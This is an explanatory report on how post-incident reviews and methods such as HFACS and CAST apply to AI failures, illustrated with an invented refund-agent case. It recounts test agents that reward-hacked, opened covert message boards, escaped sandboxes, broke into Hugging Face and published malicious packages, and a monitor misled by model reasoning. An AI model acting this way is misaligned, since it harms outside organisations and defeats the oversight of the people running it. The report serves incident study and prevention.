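# Post-Incident Reviews of AI System Failures and the Categories That Apply to Models

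## What a post-incident review is and the terms it uses

A post-incident review is an inquiry that a company, a regulator or an outside team carries out after something has gone wrong. Reviewers establish what happened and why, then recommend changes meant to prevent it from happening again. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and software companies have run such reviews for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now run them too, and the systems they examine increasingly act on their own, executing programs, browsing websites and changing databases. In these cases the operator, meaning whoever or whatever takes the actions under review, may be a model rather than a person.

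A review goes further than an incident report because it has to explain the incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, sets out 29 criteria for recording an AI incident, seven of them mandatory. Such a form lets a regulator count and compare incidents, but the paper offers no guidance on preventive or corrective action afterwards.

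### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The usual definitions also come from the OECD. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, use the term AI incident for any event, situation or run of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people develop or use an AI system or from a malfunction in it. Four kinds of harm count:

- injury to people or damage to their health
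- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The property category includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" such harm.

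A near miss is an event that could plausibly have become an incident but did not. Perset and Aranda place near misses among the hazards, a wider class that also includes standing circumstances, such as a flaw in a system's design or training. Near misses are useful to study because they can have the same causes as incidents without the damage. Whether to collect reports of them is a policy choice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the "level of risk materialization" among seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ.

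Perset and Aranda add that developing an AI system can cause harm before anyone deploys it broadly, and that an incident can arise from several AI systems interacting.

### The system under review

A model is a trained neural network. The models in this report take in and produce text, and many copies of one model can run at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by interacting with the world autonomously. In practice, an agent is a model that acts through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database.

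The scaffold is the software between the model and its tools. It builds the model's inputs, runs the tools and passes on the outputs. A faulty scaffold can cause failures by itself. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because the scaffold does not show it all the error messages. The system prompt is text that the developer supplies by default with every use, usually to describe how the model should behave. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

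A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Reviewers value it because it sometimes contains an explicit plan.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 gives an example. An agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a positive reward, so training strengthened the behaviour its designers wanted to exclude.

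### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular vulnerability, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. The agents ran with certain safeguards switched off, in sandboxes, which are computer environments that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. From 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks used an internal service for software packages to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. They found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes the intrusion chiefly to a research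 model that it never intended to release, and also to GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026).

All of this happened in testing, with agents that were not part of any deployed product, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments after the incident, the scaffold and system prompt from its products could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. The victim was still a real company, and the OECD definition covers development as well as use.

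The case also contains near misses. Agents planted altered software in an internal OpenAI store, and other test machines could have loaded it from there. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

Two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the events, the company's response, the lessons it drew and its plan of action. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines the agents' conduct. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, produced it with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, under terms agreed with OpenAI. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack.

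Both reports describe reward hacking, but they emphasize different goals for the agents. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, since agents could already produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject them. OpenAI's summary post is closer to this view, because it also describes agents that had the right answer and kept going.

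### Response and review

Emergency response comes before the review and aims to stop the damage. On 20 July OpenAI's responders blocked the evaluation, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the research model. It could take these steps without knowing why the agents had behaved as they did.

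An earlier episode in the same case shows the difference, because the response restored the package service without fixing the underlying problem. On 4 July heavy agent activity caused an outage of the service. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had identified and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new routes to the internet and to one another. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although an internal team had seen signs of the messages and the internet access in late May.

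Containment can also hinder the inquiry. OpenAI had cut off access to the research model, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it. According to OpenAI, its own researchers could not query it either.

### Contributing factors, latent conditions and root causes

A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse. In its summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI names four such factors in the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The test also contributed, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

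A latent condition is a weakness in design, training or management that was present before the incident. The unsolvable tasks were a latent condition, and so was the package service, which had its own internet access and was shared by supposedly isolated agents. Other contributing factors arise only during the incident, such as the go-ahead with a six-minute deadline that one agent posted on the board. Another agent had paused after writing in its reasoning trace that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure.

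A latent condition can be one that people already knew about. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was foreseeable because the company knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). What the company knew is relevant to its liability, but a reviewer would record the environment's weaknesses as latent conditions whichever way the case goes.

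"Root cause" is the most familiar of these terms and the hardest to use well. It usually means an underlying cause that the organisation had the power to remove and whose removal would have prevented the incident. Often there is no single such cause, although the singular term suggests there is. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI explained that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem when combined. OpenAI wrote that the July 2026 incident involved "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Ezell and colleagues also noted that a 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root cause analysis, but that the EU had not yet described how to conduct one.

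### The stages of a review

Organisations divide the work differently, but most reviews pass through eight stages.

1. The trigger is an alert, complaint or disclosure, and it produces a decision to investigate and someone to lead the work.
2. Scoping produces a written statement of the dates, systems and questions that the review will cover.
3. Evidence collection produces a preserved set of logs, transcripts, settings and interviews.
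4. Building the timeline produces a dated sequence of events, with the gaps marked.
5. Causal analysis produces an explanation of why each important step was possible; one method for it is Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), which asks why each controller in a system failed to keep it safe.
6. Classification produces labels from a fixed scheme, such as the four levels of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), so that other people can compare the incident with others.
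7. The corrective-action stage produces a list of changes, ideally each with an owner and a deadline.
8. Follow-up produces evidence on whether the organisation made the changes and whether they worked.

The trigger in the July case had two parts. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. Until then, the two companies had been separately investigating parts of the same event.

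The timeline starts long before the alert. OpenAI's table of key events opens on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the package service, almost three months before they reached Hugging Face's servers. The starting point affects which causes a reviewer can identify. A timeline that began with the alert would have left out the training runs in which, by OpenAI's account, agents had learned to probe their surroundings and been rewarded for it.

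The stages also do not run neatly in order. Wijk and colleagues planned one two-day visit to OpenAI but made three visits because they kept finding gaps in the data. They first thought that a recurring label in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to many of the others. Mistaking an agent for a project phase changes the causal analysis because it leaves out a source of the other agents' instructions.

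The scope of a review can also grow. OpenAI later searched roughly 50 petabytes of data for other unauthorised activity by its agents and has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The Hugging Face break-in remained the most severe case OpenAI had identified.

OpenAI listed corrective actions in security, monitoring, model training and incident response. It also stated that its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but an incident whose details are already known is easier to catch than a new one, so follow-up has to test whether the monitoring also catches new incidents.

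Much of this procedure was developed for human operators. Investigators could ask a pilot or a nurse what they had noticed, whether they knew the rule and how long they had been awake. An AI agent may leave thousands of lines of written reasoning, run alongside hundreds of copies of itself, and have habits from training that no one intended. The steps of a review can stay the same when the operator is a model, but it is much less clear whether the categories can.

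## Investigation methods taken from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and software

Established investigation methods differ mainly in where they stop. Some reviewers stop when they find a cause that somebody can remove, others when they have assigned a set of labels, and others only when they can explain how a whole organisation let the event happen. These differences are easiest to see on a single case, so this section applies every method to the same invented one.

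### An invented event: 300 wrong refunds

An online retailer has a customer-service agent that can look up orders and pay refunds. Under its system prompt, the agent should pay a refund when the order's status is "returned" and pass the case to a person when the customer's story conflicts with the order record. Until a Friday in May, "returned" meant that the warehouse had received the goods. That day the warehouse software team changed the field so that "returned" appeared as soon as a customer requested a return. The team posted a notice, but nobody in customer support received it, and the tool description in the model's input kept the old meaning.

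By Monday morning the agent had paid 300 refunds for goods that the warehouse did not have. In 40 of those conversations, the customer had mentioned that the parcel was still at home. An automatic fraud check approved every payment because it read the same status field. Refunds above $100 needed a person's approval. The support manager had raised that limit from $20 in the spring to shorten queues, and 210 of the 300 refunds were between $20 and $100. A supervisor saw the rise in refunds on Saturday but took it for a seasonal peak, and had no way to switch refunds off anyway. The finance team found the error on Monday when it compared refunds with warehouse stock.

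### Five whys and root cause analysis

Toyota made the five whys famous as a way of tracing faults in its factories. A team states the problem, asks why it happened, then asks why of each answer until it reaches something it can change. Five is a convention and the team can stop earlier or later. For the refunds the chain might run like this:

1. Why did the agent pay for goods that the warehouse did not have? The order status was "returned".
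2. Why was the status "returned"? The warehouse software team had changed what the word meant.
3. Why did the agent keep to the old meaning? The tool description in its input still gave it.
4. Why had nobody corrected the description? Customer support never received the notice.
5. Why did the notice not reach them? The company kept no list of the teams that relied on the field.

The company can now draw up the list, which takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. But a team that began by asking why 300 refunds went out before anyone stopped them would have ended at the missing off switch or the supervisor's misreading of the figures. At each "why", the team follows one answer and drops the rest. The chain above leaves out the fraud check, the raised limit and the 40 customers who had told the agent they still had the goods.

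The five whys is one form of root cause analysis, and more formal versions follow several branches of causes. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter from a handbook on incident reporting, describes a sequence of these techniques. Investigators first chart the events in chronological order, with the conditions that shaped each one. They add to the chart using barrier analysis, which looks for the protections that should have stopped the harm, and change analysis, which compares the incident with normal operation. They then apply a counterfactual test, in which a factor counts as a cause only if the incident would not have happened without it. Finally, they separate root causes, which threaten future safety, from causes specific to this incident.

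For the refunds, change analysis points to Friday's alteration, and the counterfactual test confirms it, since there would have been no wrong payments without the alteration. The test is less conclusive about the spending limit. Under the old limit, 210 refunds would have waited for a person to review them, but a person looking at the same status field might have approved them too. Investigators have to judge that, and also decide how far back the chart goes. Hollnagel and Macleod argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that determining a cause is more a psychological and social process than a logical one, and can never be entirely free of bias.

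### Reason's layered defences

In 1990, the psychologist James Reason proposed what safety specialists now call the Swiss cheese model of accidents. An organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures, the last unsafe acts before the accident, from latent failures, later called latent conditions.

An investigator using the model works backwards from the accident. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) illustrates this with a flight crew. The investigator starts with the crew's unsafe act, then examines the condition the crew was in, such as fatigue or poor communication. A supervisor may have contributed by pairing two inexperienced pilots and sending them into known bad weather at night. The organisation may have cut its training budget, leaving the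 supervisor no better-qualified pilots to send.

For the refunds, the investigator would list the layers that should have stopped a wrong payment: the notice of the change, the tool description, the rule about conflicting stories, the fraud check, the approval limit and the supervisor. The investigator would find a weakness in each, and would trace the one in the approval limit to a decision made months before the incident, which the five whys missed. The list would also show that the escalation rule was in place but failed in 40 conversations.

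The Swiss cheese model is less helpful for showing how the holes are related. People tend to read separate slices as independent chances to catch an error, so six layers look very safe. In this incident, the agent and the fraud check both relied on the status field, so Friday's change defeated both at once. An investigator can notice a shared dependency like this, but the model doesn't prompt them to look for one. Shappell and Wiegmann admired the model and thought it had changed how people understood accidents, but they complained that it never defined the holes, so investigators did not know what to look for.

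### HFACS and its four levels

Shappell and Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to define the failures that Reason's Swiss cheese model depicts as holes. They built the first version from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from other military services and civilian agencies. Its levels follow Reason's: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences.

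Four older terms classify what happens at the level of unsafe acts. A slip is a failure of attention in carrying out a sound plan, as when a clerk means to reject a refund but presses the wrong button. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step in a checklist. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows a wrong plan, as when the clerk pays a refund because she believes that "returned" still means what it meant last week. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, as when the clerk knows she must escalate a conflicting story but pays the refund to clear her queue.

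HFACS groups slips and lapses with errors of technique as skill-based errors. It classes mistakes as decision errors, which include applying the wrong procedure, choosing badly among several options, and failing to solve a problem for which no procedure exists. Perceptual errors are wrong responses to misleading or poor sensory information, such as a pilot misjudging altitude over dark terrain. Violations are either routine or exceptional. Routine violations are habits that those in authority tolerate, such as always driving slightly over the speed limit. Exceptional violations are out of character for the person, and management does not condone them.

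The other three levels contain twelve categories. The right-hand column gives a plausible reading of the invented event.

| Level | Category | What it covers | The refund event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Adverse mental states | Mental fatigue, distraction, fixation, attitudes such as overconfidence | Nothing established |
| Preconditions | Adverse physiological states | Illness, medication, disorientation | None |
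| Preconditions | Physical or mental limitations | A task beyond the operator's abilities | Arguably, the agent's lack of access to warehouse stock figures |
| Preconditions | Crew resource mismanagement | Poor communication and coordination | The notice that never reached customer support |
| Preconditions | Personal readiness | Arriving unfit for duty, for instance without rest | None |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | Missing guidance, training or oversight | The supervisor's failure to check the rise in refunds |
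| Unsafe supervision | Planned inappropriate operations | Schedules or pairings that create undue risk | The $100 limit |
| Unsafe supervision | Failure to correct a known problem | Leaving a known deficiency in place | None, since the supervisor misread the rise |
| Unsafe supervision | Supervisory violations | Supervisors who knowingly break rules | None |
| Organisational influences | Resource management | Allocation of staff, money and equipment | The $100 limit again, as a saving in staff time |
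| Organisational influences | Organisational climate | Structure, policies and culture | Unclear ownership of the status field |
| Organisational influences | Operational process | Procedures, time pressure and oversight | No procedure for announcing changes to shared fields |

At the level of unsafe acts, 260 refunds look like decision errors, because the agent applied the right procedure for a situation that no longer existed. The other 40 are harder to classify. Reviewers would call a refund an error if the agent failed to connect the customer's remark with the escalation rule, and a violation if it registered the conflict and paid anyway. To choose between them, reviewers have to establish something like intent, which is already difficult with a person and raises further questions with a model.

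HFACS covers supervision and management in this event more fully than the five whys did. Its levels work as a checklist, so an investigator who has filled in the bottom row has at least considered the organisation. HFACS handles the changed field less well. Every heading in the 2000 version describes a human failing, so the change appears only indirectly, as poor coordination or a missing procedure. Later versions added the operator's surroundings. The US military's edition, the Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), has preconditions for the physical and technological environment, where the field would fit.

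Under that edition, investigators first establish the sequence of events and all its causes, then work out how the causes relate to one another, and only then assign codes. Finally, they write an evidence-based statement to support each code. According to the guidance, if they struggle to write the statement, the code probably does not apply. The edition also replaces violations with "known deviations", which it divides into work-arounds, widespread practices that a unit has come to accept, and plain indiscipline. The new name is less accusing, but the category still applies only if the operator knew the standard.

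### CAST and the control structure

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed CAST and published a handbook for it in 2019. The method treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person, organisation or machine that directs a process and receives feedback about it. Each controller relies on a process model, which is its picture of the state of that process. Accidents happen when the controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can occur even when each one does what its designers or managers asked. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on CAST, investigators should move from asking "who" to asking why people behaved as they did.

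The analysis has five parts:

1. **Basic information.** Investigators name the loss, the hazardous state that led to it and the safety constraint that the system should have enforced. For the refunds, the loss is money, the hazard is a payment made before the goods arrive, and the constraint is that no payment may go out until the warehouse confirms receipt. They also list the events, without yet calling any of them a cause.
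2. **The control structure.** They draw the controllers, the instructions that pass downwards and the feedback that comes back. Company management directs the warehouse software team and the support manager. The support manager sets the prompt and the spending limit, and the agent controls payments. The agent's feedback about the goods comes from the status field. The support manager's feedback about the agent arrives on Monday.
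3. **Each controller's part in the loss.** For every controller, investigators write down its safety responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, the circumstances, and the flaws in its process model. The software team believed that its notice reached everyone who used the field. The support manager raised the limit believing that the fraud check was an independent safeguard.
4. **Flaws in the structure as a whole.** These are weaknesses that no single controller could see, such as missing feedback, poor coordination and gradual changes in how the system ran. Nobody owned the meaning of the status field. The supervisor had a view of the problem and no control over it, while the people who could have switched refunds off could not see them.
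5. **An improvement programme.** The recommendations follow from the flaws. The company could base the fraud check on the warehouse's own stock count, show refund totals to the support manager every hour, and give supervisors an off switch.

Of the methods covered so far, only CAST has steps that lead investigators directly to the fact that two safeguards depend on the same field. When investigators trace the feedback for each controller, they reach the status field twice.

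In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) analysed a health system that used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile entered automatically, and those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation. The developers had trained the model on insurance claims to predict future costs as a proxy for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

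An analysis that traced only a short causal chain would have stopped at the choice of cost as a stand-in. Walsh and Schulker also found that the administrators who approved the model could not see how it worked, and that administrators, doctors and engineers all lacked feedback on its performance in use. Doctors trusted the scores and showed a similar bias when they assigned patients themselves, so giving them more of the decisions would not necessarily have helped. The recommendations included predicting the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost, publishing anonymised results by group, and involving medical experts in the design.

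Walsh and Schulker list several reasons each for the administrators, engineers and doctors, but only one for the algorithm, that it was in effect predicting claims instead of needs. This restates the design choice, which is adequate for a scoring formula but would be less so for the refund agent, where a reviewer wants to know why the system failed to apply the escalation rule 40 times when the rule was in its input. CAST includes a place to record the answer but no technique for finding it.

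Red Hat, a software company, notes that Leveson's account of CAST, an accident analysis method, assumes a physical system. It still thinks the method adapts well and recommends it for service outages, presenting it as a replacement for root cause analysis.

### Error precursors

The Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), written for American nuclear and research sites, lists error precursors, which are workplace conditions that make a mistake more likely. Nuclear operators can use the list before anything goes wrong. According to EFCOG, a group of contractors that run the department's facilities, the list came from an industry database of nuclear events and from research on ergonomics and human performance.

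The precursors fall into four groups:

- **Task demands** include time pressure, heavy workload, repetitive actions, steps that nobody can undo, and unclear standards.
- **Individual capabilities** include unfamiliarity with the task, missing knowledge, poor communication habits, illness and unsafe attitudes.
- **The work environment** includes distractions, departures from routine, and confusing displays or controls.
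- **Human nature** includes stress, habit and unexamined assumptions.

Before a job, a supervisor goes through the list, marks the conditions that are present, and removes or compensates for them. After an incident, an investigator can use the same list to see which conditions were present. Department of Energy investigators now have more reason to do this because the department rewrote its standard for causal analysis, *DOE-STD-1197-2024* (2024), to reflect the same ideas about human performance.

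In the refund case, reviewers can use the list to quickly identify a departure from routine, a misleading display, repetitive work and payments that the company would struggle to get back. Most of these conditions would have been worth attention on an ordinary day, when they are easy to fix. But the list doesn't rank them by importance to this event or show how one led to another. It also focuses on the job, so it doesn't cover the support manager's decision in the spring.

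EFCOG describes precursors as noticeable, even obvious, to people who look for them, but the most important one in this case was neither. On the customer-support side, the status field looked the same on Saturday as it had on Thursday, and a supervisor with the list in hand could have checked the agent's work without seeing anything unusual.

### The blameless postmortem

Google developed site reliability engineering, the practice of having software engineers keep large online services running. These engineers write a postmortem after each serious outage. The team decides in advance what will trigger one, such as a certain number of affected users or any loss of data. Someone who worked on the response drafts it, covering the impact, the timeline, the causes, how the team detected and fixed the fault, and what went well or badly. The team adds follow-up tasks, each with an owner. Colleagues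 review the draft, and the team shares the finished document widely within the company.

"Blameless" means the writers assume everyone acted reasonably on the information they had. They describe what an engineer did and what the screen showed at the time, without looking for a culprit, partly because people who expect punishment leave things out.

Blame may also be ineffective. Reason (1997) wrote that the familiar reactions, such as writing another procedure or blaming and retraining the person involved, may not make an organisation any more resistant to accidents. They persist because they relieve anxiety by letting managers be seen to act. A retailer that added "be careful with refunds" to its system prompt and closed the case would be reacting in much the same way.

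For the refund event, the postmortem's strength is its coverage of detection and response, which the other methods barely address. The timeline would show two days between the first wrong payment and its discovery, with a missed chance to catch the error on Saturday. The follow-up list would probably include an alert on the number of refunds and an automatic test that fails when a shared field changes. The postmortem has no theory of causes, so the team has to bring its own method, often the five whys, and takes on that method's gaps. A postmortem also tends to cover only the team's own service, so it might leave out the spring decision to raise the limit to shorten queues, which was business policy.

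The blameless approach needs some adjustment when the operator is a model. A reviewer need not worry that the agent will withhold information to protect its job, but the people who wrote its prompt, raised its limit and changed the field might. A review that attributes the whole failure to "the AI" would avoid blaming these people, but it would also learn very little from them.

### Counting causes or explaining them

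The main dispute about these methods concerns classification. Its supporters want to learn from many incidents together. Shappell and Wiegmann started from the estimate that human error contributes to 70 to 80% of aviation accidents. They argued that this figure was useless on its own because nobody had organised the accident databases around a theory of error. Safety money therefore followed fashion and individual research interests. With a common set of categories, an air force could see which kinds of error were frequent, design a programme to reduce one of them and later check whether it had declined. By 2000, investigators had applied HFACS, Shappell and Wiegmann's set of categories, to about 1,000 military aviation accidents. Regulators have also called for lessons to be shared and analysed by theme across a whole industry, according to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating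 and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026).

Leveson and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, object that a label can end an inquiry too early. Calling the refunds "decision errors" only restates that the decisions were wrong. Investigators need to find out why paying seemed right at the time, and the reason is in the tool description, which no category of operator error covers. Critics also think that schemes like HFACS overemphasize the operator's role. The operator's act is the last event before the harm and usually the best documented, so investigators can always code it. Evidence about budgets and management decisions is harder to get, so they more easily leave those categories empty.

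Medicine provides some support for the worry. In *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, a doctoral thesis that Leveson co-supervised, Wong (2021) observes that in-depth analyses of hospital incidents often focus on frontline staff's errors and assign blame.

The best evidence that CAST finds more comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes how commission staff were taught the method, used it in small groups on two real events, and then compared their findings with the official investigations. The official results lacked most of what the staff had found, including mistaken engineering assumptions, management factors, and the reasons behind people's unsafe actions.

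The trial tested whether staff could learn CAST, and it is weak evidence that CAST is the better method. An expert facilitator answered questions throughout, and about a third of the participants missed some sessions. Thomas and colleagues report what CAST added to the official analyses but do not list anything it overlooked. They compared CAST with licensees' event reports and root cause analyses, so the trial does not show how it would compare with a careful HFACS investigation. A longer list of causes is useful only if acting on it prevents more accidents, which the trial did not measure.

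Shappell and Wiegmann already addressed much of the criticism in their 2000 report. They called it "overly simplistic, if not naive" to write off accidents as pilot error, and compared focusing only on unsafe acts to treating a fever without considering the underlying disease. Some of their definitions lead investigators to look further up the organization. For example, an investigator who finds a routine violation must then identify the people in authority who failed to enforce the rule.

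Shappell and Wiegmann also used their categories to raise questions that an investigation had left open. In January 1982 an airliner crashed into the Potomac River in Washington after its captain repeatedly dismissed the first officer's concern about the engine readings. The official report did not specifically address how the airline had paired the two men. Shappell and Wiegmann's category of planned inappropriate operations covers such decisions, and they suggested that the pairing might have been equally responsible. Sluss takes the same view of the current version in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0*, a US Air Force safety article. He describes its purpose as analysing flaws in the safety management system instead of individual failure.

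The reply is fair as a description of what HFACS permits, but the Department of Defense guidance supports both sides in part on what HFACS encourages. Investigators must find all the causes before they look at any codes, which answers the charge that labels replace analysis. But the guidance also requires at least one individual precondition for every unsafe act, whatever the organisation did, and has no such requirement for supervision or management. In the refund event, an investigator would have to attribute some condition to the agent even if the tool description explained everything.

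Under the same guidance, investigators should drop codes that prove contentious and consider which codes best support the corrective actions they need. This is sensible for getting a problem fixed, but the resulting totals partly reflect what investigators wanted to fix, and an analyst who treats them as a neutral survey of causes will be misled. The $100 limit causes a simpler problem of the same kind, because two careful reviewers could set it at different levels.

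Counting and explaining are compatible, though, and Walsh and Schulker did both. Before their hospital analysis, they reviewed 100 events from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and found the same 7 kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard recurring. Injury and property damage were the most common losses. None of the losses or hazards was specific to AI, although the unsafe actions behind them might be. Leveson's own book, *Engineering a Safer World*, includes a general classification of accident causes based on controllers, the processes they control, and communication between them. So her objection to HFACS is partly about which categories to use and what must come before them.

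Software can also help sort investigators' findings afterwards. Irshad and Walsh (2024), in *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, used language-processing tools and expert judgement to look for recurring errors in 3,826 aviation records and 2,979 rail records. They identified fourteen human errors in aviation and nine in rail, with three common to both. They worked from the passages where investigators stated the causes, so the results could not include causes that investigators had not recorded.

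A model's errors are harder to count than a pilot's. An aviation accident usually involves one crew and a handful of unsafe acts, whereas the retailer's agent repeated one misreading 300 times over a weekend. Its reviewers could reasonably enter that in a database as 300 decision errors, as one faulty tool description, or as 260 errors and 40 possible violations. If the database also included other companies' incidents, the first entry would make operator error look like the overwhelming cause of AI failures, while the second would make it almost disappear.

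## Who writes the review, what it covers and what is published

When an AI system fails, the company that built or ran it usually writes the review. The company has the logs, its engineers know the system, and it can often rerun the model. It also decides which dates to examine, which causes to name and how much to publish.

### Five published reviews

OpenAI wrote two accounts of the GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering, a short one on 29 April 2025 and a fuller one on 2 May. That September, Anthropic published a postmortem of three infrastructure faults that had worsened its Claude models' answers over several weeks. In both cases, users had complained before the company understood the cause.

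The three reviews from 2026 concern agents that reached real systems during tests. Two cover the Hugging Face break-in, and the third is a disclosure Anthropic made on 30 July. According to BTW Media, Anthropic went through 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, from three incidents, in which Claude models had compromised systems at three real organisations.

| Review | Author | Scope | Timeline | Causes named | Actions | Left open |
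|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI | One update and the decision to release it | Release on 24–25 April, rollback from 28 April | Training changes that may have combined badly; no release test for flattery | Treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch; add tests for flattery | How much each training change contributed |
| Anthropic on infrastructure, 2025 | Anthropic | Three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude | First fault on 5 August, fixes in September | Misrouted requests, a server misconfiguration, a compiler bug | More sensitive quality tests, run on live systems; better debugging tools | What the bad answers cost users |
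| OpenAI on Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI, with outside advisers | The agents' activity, the response and the lessons | 8 May to July, in the main account | Weak isolation, reward hacking, persistence, communication between agents | Changes to security, monitoring, training and incident response | How OpenAI handles warning signs during training and testing |
| Wijk and colleagues on Hugging Face, 2026 | Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research | The agents' behaviour and reasoning | 26 June to 13 July | Impossible tasks, a shared package service, agents inclined to help one another | None, by agreement | How training produced the behaviour |
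| Anthropic on its cyber tests, 2026 | Anthropic | Evaluation runs in which Claude reached real systems | Three incidents disclosed on 30 July | A misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left a path to the internet | A much wider search of transcripts | Incidents that the first search missed |

Government bodies have begun to write such reports too. The UK AI Security Institute wrote an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing, which Wijk and colleagues link to when they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

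In the two reviews from 2025, the remedies closely match the causes. For example, Anthropic traced bad answers to a compiler bug and worked around it. The 2026 reviews have to explain both how agents got access to a real system and why they used it, and a company can explain the access without making much progress on why the agents used it.

In the tests Anthropic disclosed, for example, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company's testing partner, had left a usable connection. That explains how Claude could reach a stranger's servers, but not why the three models behaved differently once they were there. According to BTW Media, one scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised an application before it stopped, while another published a malicious software package.

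Anthropic returned to the subject on 9 September, after searching roughly 481 million transcripts and finding a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed other organisations' systems in January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the cause as a misconfiguration, much as in July. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a blog post by the company noze, treats the September assessment as a revision that gives more weight to the models' biased reasoning. It cites a finding that an automated monitor flagged 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. If that is right, the monitor had relied on the model's own explanation, and a human reviewer who did the same could make the same mistake. Both readings can be true, since a misconfigured test and a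 model that explains away signs of a real target are different contributing factors.

A published review can also need correcting. In September, OpenAI updated its Hugging Face report to say that agents had not exploited any vulnerability to set up the first message board, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The agents had used shared credentials that OpenAI gave them for installing software. This changes which corrective actions are needed, because a security patch can't close a channel that agents open with permissions they already have.

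### The terms of the METR investigation

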